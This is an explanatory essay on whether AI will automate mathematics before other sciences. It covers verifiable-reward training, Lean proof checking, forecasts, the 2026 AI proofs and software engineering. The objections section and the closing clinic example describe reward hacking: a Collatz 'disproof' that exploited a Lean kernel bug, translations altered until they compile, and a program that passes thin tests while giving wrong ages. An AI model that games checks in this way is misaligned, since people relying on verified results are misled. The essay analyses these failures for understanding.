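# Will AI automate mathematics before the other sciences?

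## What the question asks, and the case that mathematics comes first

Automating science means having AI systems do the work that researchers have so far done themselves, such as posing hypotheses, proving theorems, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. Researchers disagree about which science will be automated first. Many expect mathematics, because a computer can check a proof or a numerical answer very easily, and developers can train AI on whatever a computer can check. Others put software engineering or AI research first, or expect the largest gains in the laboratory. Still others accept that AI will prove most theorems but think that theory building, which means creating definitions, conjectures and frameworks, will be among the last tasks to be automated.

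Part of the disagreement is about the word "automated", which can refer to three measures. The *hardest result* is the best single thing AI has achieved in a field. The *share of work* is how much of the field's ordinary work AI does without people. The *choice of direction* is about who decides what is worth doing.

Mathematics and AI research show how widely these can differ. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of machine-checkable code. Few fields can match that on hardest result. But Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859, so the proof is no evidence that AI chooses the direction of mathematics, and a single proof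 reveals little about how much of mathematicians' ordinary work AI does. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an AI model whose core contributors rated how independently AI had worked on each part of the project. They gave running experiments and deployment level 4 of 5, meaning that AI plans, executes and iterates within goals that people set. They gave the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms level 2, meaning that AI only executes predefined workflows. These are one team's ratings of itself, but they describe a field that could lead on share of work without any result as famous as Alpöge's, and in which people still choose the direction.

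Other writers on automated research make similar distinctions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting a system's autonomy separately from its capability and the importance of its discoveries. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) treats direction-setting as a separate measure, on a scale from operational decisions to independently choosing research directions. Share of work is harder to measure. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 mathematics listings on the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than a year earlier and 11.9% more than they expected from the trend in other fields. Wider use of AI would explain the increase, but a count of papers cannot show how much of the work AI did.

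### Training on answers that a machine can check

The case for mathematics rests on a training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer gives a language model a problem and has it produce a group of separate attempts. An automatic check scores each attempt, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The check may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, or pass a proof to a proof assistant. In the version that *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes as a default, group relative policy optimisation, the training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

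weight = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Finally, it adjusts the model to make the word choices in positively weighted attempts more likely and those in negatively weighted attempts less likely. It then moves on to the next problem.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, the square root of 0.25 × 0.75. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Correct attempts get more weight when they are rarer. If only 1 of the 8 had been correct, its weight would have been +2.65. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. But the method is crude, because every word of a successful attempt gets the same weight, whether or not it helped, and it takes a great many attempts to separate the useful steps from the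 useless ones.

If all 8 attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 8 succeed, as *F-GRPO* (2026) points out. *Don't Waste Mistakes* reports a training run with 16 attempts per problem in which nearly 45% of groups failed entirely early on and about 35% still did at the end. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail all 8 attempts 92% of the time. A single lucky success doesn't help much either, because the whole adjustment then depends on one or two attempts. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the resulting signal as sparse and noisy. So training needs problems of graded difficulty, many of them just within the model's reach, because a model learns nothing from a famous open conjecture it never solves, even if its attempts can be checked reliably.

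### What a proof assistant checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, a small core program called the kernel checks each step of the derivation and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Mathematicians can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

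Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

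That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. But a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The first is correct. The second omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false, so failed attempts to prove it would probably expose the error. The third swaps the order of "there exists" and "for every", so it means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since you can take the same point, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

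*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately AI systems translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real translation errors. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better. A follow-up review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejected translations to translation errors, and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge.

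Textbook statements are short, however. In research projects, the meaning of a theorem can depend on definitions spread over many files. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, collected 197 cases from 18 real projects and asked models whether the formal version matched the source. The best model was right in 82.7% of cases, while answering "misaligned" every time would have scored 56%. GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference answers and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the figure partly measures agreement between models. *LeanReviewBench* also cites an OpenAI manuscript about two-dimensional complexes whose Lean version omits the two-dimensional condition, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Xena estimates that around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the corresponding paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

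The difficulty largely disappears when a vetted library already contains the statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within about a day, checking the statement separately from the derivation. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's, and several separately written checkers accepted the derivation. For the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, a proposed formal statement alone relied on over 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked the definitions, according to Xena.

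Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a different complaint in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. If an AI translates a written proof into Lean and Lean accepts the result, the theorem holds, but the written proof may still be wrong because the AI can replace a bad step with a good one. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not match its written proof. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but less so for training, because the reward requires only a correct statement and a valid derivation of it.

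### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) turned the connection between checking and training into a general rule. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions, which the table applies to a formal proof, a program with tests, and an experiment on whether a compound slows the growth of cultured cells.

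| Condition | Formal proof | Program with tests | Cell experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the statement is right | Yes, as far as the tests capture what the user wants | Mostly for the growth reading, less for what it implies about patients |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Usually; the largest proofs need far longer | Usually | No, cells need days or weeks |
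| Scalable: many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only with more plates, reagents and robots |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Very low for the derivation | Moderate, since wrong programs can pass thin tests | High, since cells and batches vary |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No, Lean accepts or rejects | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Yes, growth is a quantity |

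The formal proof does best on the first four conditions and worst on the fifth, where the cell experiment does well. Wei suggests averaging all-or-nothing scores, such as a proof's, over many examples. Formal proofs are also not always quick to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after the company lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

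As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is limited evidence because, as Wei also observes, hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. "Proportional" is also an analogy, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale. The rule does support a rough ordering, with proofs and tested programs close together and the cell experiment well behind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI scientists, gives a similar ranking, with formal verifiers in the top tier and executable tests and physical measurements below. Neither ranking puts mathematics far ahead of software.

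### Hilton's forecast

The most developed forecast of this kind is *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the alignment organisation ARC. Hilton considered it plausible that within four to eight years AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. The forecast does not consider the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, or that a catastrophe or an agreed slowdown interrupts it.

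Hilton starts with games. Researchers reached superhuman play with relatively little effort in board games and video games, where a computer could easily supply the score. Exploration and finding the right sequence of exercises were also obstacles, but easier ones to overcome. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, Google DeepMind built its prover AlphaProof on AlphaZero, the algorithm that had mastered board games, and used Lean to check its proofs. Hilton also points to how quickly AI has progressed, from struggling with grade-school sums to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in four years.

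AI cannot surpass people just by imitating them, so a fixed stock of human problems and solutions will not be enough. Hilton names two ingredients that would be enough, given sufficient scale. The first is automatic problem generation, which must cover most of the mathematics people care about and supply finely graded difficulty, as the 8 failed attempts show. The second is reliable translation between ordinary mathematical language and formal language, so that the model cannot earn rewards with arguments that merely look right.

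Translation has improved quickly since then. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing runs to about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. According to Hales, AI formalised the prime number theorem in September 2025, with human guidance whenever it got stuck. He also lists AI formalisations of large parts of a topology textbook in January 2026, large parts of 26 textbooks in May, and Fermat's Last Theorem in September, which took 11 days. Problem generation has made less progress. Ding and colleagues describe systems that pose and prove their own conjectures, but the provable statements these systems supply do not yet cover what mathematicians care about.

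Hilton expected the rest of the economy to lag by two to five years or more. Some improvement would carry over from checkable tasks, but where that proved too slow, companies would have to collect expensive feedback from long real-world projects, and setting up ways to do this takes years. Hilton cross-checked this forecast against AI revenues, which stood at around 0.01% of world output. Two tenfold increases, each over four years, would bring them to about 1% by 2033.

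Hilton also defined a "vastly superhuman" AI as one that, given a mathematical problem, returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours or so, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in, say, ten years. A single spectacular proof does not meet this standard, because the AI must be able to solve any such problem that quickly. The AI proofs of 2026 are more relevant to whether AI can solve problems of the required difficulty than to whether it can do so reliably. Hilton nonetheless concluded by mid-2026, in *The future of human mathematics* (2026), that the earlier forecast had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

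The argument supports mathematics being automated before biology much better than it supports mathematics being automated before programming. The lag is between mathematics and white-collar work in general. The post describes progress in coding as similarly fast to progress in mathematics, or perhaps a little slower, and in the discussion below it Hilton expected software tasks that are easy to check to stay "pretty close to math".

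### Objections and replies

A model trained on a score may learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model trained to write proofs could do this by finding a bug in the program that checks them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that a simple arithmetic rule always leads back to 1, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. A week-old version of an independently written checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug.

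Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. By October, Lean came with a checker, con-leche, that has its own formal proof of consistency, assuming set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A version of the checker in another programming language guards against faults in the underlying software. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). This is reassuring about agents at work but somewhat less so about training, where an exploit found by chance would still be rewarded.

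The formal statement is more vulnerable to error than the proof checker. When Zhang and colleagues let their agent see Lean's error messages, far more of its translations compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. Repairing code until it compiles can change its meaning, and even a perfect kernel would not catch the change. Hilton's argument therefore depends much more on good translation than on bug-free checkers.

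A commenter in Hilton's thread disputed that formal language is needed at all, guessing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached olympiad gold in 2025 by training AI to check informal proofs robustly. *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning* (2025) partly supports this guess. Those two companies used informal reasoning, while ByteDance and Harmonic reached a similar level with Lean. The commenter added that human mathematics has also mostly advanced through informal checking, and that if AI can learn to judge arguments in ordinary language, the skill should extend to other fields that are fairly easy to check, such as software engineering. That would shrink the lead of mathematics.

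Hilton agreed that formalisation had not driven the olympiad results and that informal proof could in principle lead to superhuman ability. But Hilton suspected that the training still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which nobody has for problems that people can't solve, and thought machine learning was less robust than people. Using proof assistants seemed natural to Hilton, since AI already handled them better than most mathematicians.

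OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 offers evidence for both sides. More than half of its 722 papers had no Lean code, and according to Xena the following month, OpenAI had retracted three of those because of a sign error. That is a small number, but it reflects only the errors that readers had found in about a month. *FaithSieve* (2026) combines formal and informal checking by grading written proofs with Lean evidence for individual steps, and it counts that evidence only if the formal step matches the written one. Informal checking seems good enough to narrow the lead of mathematics, but no one has shown that it remains reliable where people can no longer catch its mistakes.

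The same commenter thought the forecast might depend heavily on setting aside AI's effect on its own development, since AI that is very good at checkable tasks could also take over much research engineering. Another reader doubted that proofs are what limits progress in mathematics, having heard from some mathematicians that the shortage is of ideas about what to prove, which are much harder to check. Hilton's test doesn't measure whether AI can produce such ideas, because a person supplies the problem. In the 2026 essay, Hilton also imagines AI that surpasses people at building theories, with people choosing problems for it as if from a menu. But Hilton's prediction that superhuman ability is likely before the end of the decade covers only purely formal problems, such as theorem proving.

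## AI results in mathematics, and whether theory building is the hardest part

In 2026 AI went from proving minor results to settling some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted the famous problems solved each year, using Wikipedia's list and Claude's help. Mathematicians solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. By the end of November 2026, 13 had been solved that year, all with AI. One of the 13 is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is physics and not a proof, but the increase is large even without it.

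### The results of 2026

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the fluid in the equations to infinite speed. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced an AI-assisted proof of the stronger result that this can happen with no outside force. Pagel describes their proof as a claimed solution. But people supplied the original strategy. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

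OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%. Full solutions were therefore about 6% of the problems posed. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for single objects that break a rule.

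Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. On 20 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, though several without one had.

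The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost at about that of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The best-known result in the release, the quasi-Riemann theorem, probably cost far more, since OpenAI acknowledges that it did not come from the standard procedure. The theorem confines certain zeros of a function to the middle three quarters of a strip, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would put them on the strip's centre line.

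Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis in November needed much more human guidance than the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's report that the proof took Alpöge months of expert-guided work with Claude, while most of the October results came from a single prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. He says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting and found the right analogue of that setting for the real problem, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code, and Pagel points out that no human has read it.

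Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant efficiently, and the conjecture is that they cannot compute the permanent efficiently. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had regarded it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

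AI has also become much faster at translating existing mathematics into Lean. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that formalising a proof usually took five to ten times as long as writing it. Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and the formalisation contained some 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. By 9 November, Quanta reports, Anthropic could do this in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. But Quanta describes Meta's May formalisation of 26 textbooks as riddled with errors.

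### What forecasters expected

Almost everyone expected this to take longer. In March Klowden and Tao judged deep conjectures to be out of reach for AI working alone. In May *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said in it that a hundred pages was beyond them. The quasi-Riemann paper, which appeared five months later, has 199 pages. In August *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that language models could solve major outstanding problems in many fields (Tao, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*,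 2026).

As recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer more bullish on AI than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reported that models had reached 94% by September.

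Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, came closer early in 2026, when he expected that within a few years AI would produce work comparable to the best few papers without human help. In May he told Castelvecchi that he was unimpressed by the results so far but puzzled that there weren't more of them, since the models could draw on more mathematics than any person and work without tiring. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results at Fields Medal level, which suggests that even his forecast was too cautious.

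All these forecasts concern problems that people had already posed. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 Fields medallists, predicted that within a few years AI would also be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions. Sergiu Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Other forecasters' errors don't settle this disagreement, because nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about theory building.

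### Understanding as the product

Bill Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On this view, a famous conjecture matters mainly because people have to develop new ideas to solve it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a former research mathematician, bases an argument about AI on this view.

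Bessis says that in one of his papers the main theorem was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist, and then finding definitions that made it simple to express. One of those definitions was later the key to his proof of a classical conjecture about symmetry groups. The proof made his reputation, but he thinks the definition was the better mathematics. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, also says that proofs were not the main difficulty in developing one of his central concepts, which he called diamonds. Finding the name took months, and finding the correct definition took another two or three years.

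Klainerman's example is the quintic equation. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the group of symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. A system that scored only proofs would have given Abel the top score but could not have scored Galois's framework.

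Bessis argues that people find proving theorems so difficult that they could make progress only by building concepts, so a solved conjecture was good evidence that somebody had found a new one. AI weakens that evidence because a model can train on millions of papers, while a mathematician reads a few hundred in a career, and can apply an idea from one field to solve a problem in another. Bessis calls the results still available this way the Overhang and expects it to be gigantic. AI could keep producing such results for years without inventing anything. Developers have no direct way to train AI to build concepts, because no checker can score how fruitful a definition or question is. Klainerman adds that the training data consists of finished work, which leaves out the thinking that led to it.

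*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) criticises people who dismiss each AI achievement as soon as it happens and name a harder one as the real test, which it calls a shell game. The charge fits many sceptics, but not Thurston, who died in 2012, before the recent AI results, or Bessis, who stated his view in advance. Earlier in 2026, Bessis imagined a laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and argued that this would not amount to solving mathematics. Tao similarly expects that within a decade AI will be able to do much of what mathematicians now spend their time on, and that mathematicians will find it wasn't the most important part of their work. Bessis also concedes that machines will probably surpass people at building concepts eventually, and denies only that current trends lead straight there.

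### What specialists found in the proofs

If Bessis is right, the new proofs should contain many clever connections and few new concepts. Examples of such connections are easy to find. One is in the solution to Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave it to ChatGPT, which solved it in its original terms and, according to Tao, implicitly linked the numbers to probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared this to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". The case is one of the few concrete signs that people and AI differ in which ideas they pursue, and here human taste hindered the specialists.

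In May an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grows barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, according to the announcement quoted in a discussion opened by tedsanders, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so the result was a surprise, but a counterexample can settle a question without producing a new theory.

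Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected first responses to the October release. Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He wrote that the two problems could not be further apart. His reaction supports Bessis as much as it challenges him, because the trick was already in the literature and the model found new places to use it. The quasi-Riemann paper also builds on existing work. It proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that survive a series of filters, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The number theorist Frank Calegari nonetheless said that no one had imagined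 proving so strong a result without also getting the Riemann hypothesis.

Even if AI results in mathematics only recombine existing ideas, that is a weak objection to them. While Bessis was writing up what he considered his most creative idea, he discovered that it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in another branch of mathematics. He still regards that moment as the high point of his career. If the overlap doesn't diminish his achievement, it is hard to see why it should diminish a model's.

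The best candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after the October release, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She could not read OpenAI's paper without AI help because it was so badly written, with irrelevant citations and no explanation of why earlier results applied. She also reported that the proof uses a completely new code (a scheme for encoding information), which is built recursively and resembles neither of the standard ones. She called it "alien craziness" and suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

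Others struggled with the papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), said a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

A concept proves its worth when other people use it, and there are early signs of this for methods from AI systems. The quasi-Riemann theorem had a follow-up paper almost immediately, and four other papers in the October release cite it. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October, known as the Stepanov determinant, and ends with the full proof on 16 November. A mathematician seems to have taken an idea from one AI system and, working with another, proved the hypothesis within six weeks. But the method develops an older argument by Stepanov, and neither it nor Moshkovitz's strange code is yet a definition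 or theory that mathematicians have adopted as they adopted Galois's groups.

### Hard to do, or hard to measure

AI may be bad at building theories, or people may have no good way to tell whether it is. The evidence that it is bad at this is weaker than it looks. Some of that evidence comes from First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026. Litt estimated that the combined AI attempts solved six to eight of them. He observed that people solving such problems often develop useful new objects and terminology, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Bessis points to a 200,000-line AI formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, which contained no general definitions that other projects could reuse. He rated the models' ability to turn such code into usable library mathematics as barely above zero.

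Both observations predate the models that produced the autumn's results, and both describe what AI did when asked for a proof. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems and published the solutions, so the October papers show little about what the model would do if asked for a theory.

Theory building has no score, which makes it hard to train as well as hard to measure. That is a good reason to expect AI to lag there, but not a conclusive one, because the link Bessis describes between theorems and concepts could also help AI. If the hardest theorems can't be proved without new concepts, then rewarding models for proofs will indirectly reward them for inventing concepts. The code in the Unique Games proof may be an early example. However, the Overhang could also be large enough that models seldom need to invent anything.

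Outsiders could judge this better if they knew how the model found the proofs. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be checked. OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it attempted, so Marcus overstated the case when he wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate. His main point stands, because outsiders can't learn from a success rate where an idea came from.

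On Thurston's view, the product of mathematics is human understanding, so a theory that only machines understand is unfinished, however good AI becomes. By that standard, much of the 2026 record is unfinished. According to Torres, Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. He called the Navier–Stokes proof with no outside force readable but incomplete, and put the Riemann proof last. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract that proof's ideas. But AI can shorten that work. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a usable statement of what one part of the Unique Games proof established, GPT-6 Astra assembled one from claims scattered across the paper. Aaronson thinks people who understood all 372 solutions would find new uses for them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless one is happy to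 leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

People still decide which problems matter, but the October release raised the question of who gets to decide. OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, and the Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), protested that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, including a company that mathematicians dislike, and that no one could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers had models this capable.

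## The case that software engineering or AI research comes first

Programs are almost as well suited to easy checking as proofs are. Developers can train AI on code with the same verifiable rewards, and Hilton expected easily checked software tasks to stay close to mathematics. Code also earns far more money than proofs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion in 2025. He didn't say how much of that came from coding, but theorem proving can't have contributed much, since OpenAI published its October results for free.

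The money pays for the graded exercises that reinforcement learning needs. Patel mentioned companies whose business seems to be building such exercises, for instance to teach models to use the messaging program Slack. Customers seem unlikely to pay for as many exercises in algebraic topology.

The main reason for expecting AI research to come first is that AI companies also use their own models, so a model that writes better training code helps to build its successor. A better successor could then speed up mathematics, biology and everything else, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do little to improve the model that found it.

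Software engineering is a large part of that work, but it is not a science. Engineers succeed when they build something that a user wants and that works. AI researchers form hypotheses about how models learn, test them in experiments and interpret the results, so AI research is the field to compare with mathematics. Some of its experiments are easy to score. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, for example, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. A computer can rank the entries by time, which satisfies the only one of Wei's conditions that a formal proof fails. But testing whether a trick that works on a small model also works on a large one takes much more computing power, and researchers cannot use an automatic score to decide which questions deserve it.

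### From 90% of the code to 90% fewer engineers

In the February interview, Amodei expected AI to do "end-to-end coding" within one or two years, barring shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan. His only fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. In his 2024 essay, he had hoped AI would multiply discoveries of that last kind. Despite this doubt, he gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

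In 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of the lines of code. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but called it a very weak criterion. People had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He set out the stages in between:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
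4. AI does all of today's tasks, and engineers move on to higher-level work such as managing.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that without needing supervision. This saves 27% of the week, so the engineer can do about 1.37 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.73). If AI writes every line, the engineer can do only about 1.43 times as much. If AI does 90% of all the engineer's tasks, the engineer can do 10 times as much. Even then, demand for engineers would fall by 90% only if customers wanted no more software than before. Amodei thinks going from 90% to 100% of lines makes a big difference to productivity, which could be true if engineers spend much of their time checking the AI's code and fixing what it can't do.

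Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, already write all the code that computers run. He also saw no flood of new software from people using AI tools. Amodei agreed that lines of code and productivity are different things. He attributed part of the delay to large companies, which are slow to adopt anything because they have legal reviews, security permissions and old systems to rewrite. Patel was unconvinced, arguing that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee because it can read the company's entire message history in minutes.

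### A program that passes its tests

Software tests are also a weaker check than a proof assistant. Suppose a clinic asks an AI for a program that calculates patients' ages, so that it can identify those under 18. The AI's program subtracts the year of birth from the current year. The clinic has two tests, both dated 1 December 2026. A patient born on 15 January 2000 should be 26, and one born on 30 June 1990 should be 36. The program passes both. But on the same date, it gives the age of a patient born on 20 December 2008 as 18, when that patient is still 17. A model in training would have received full reward for this program.

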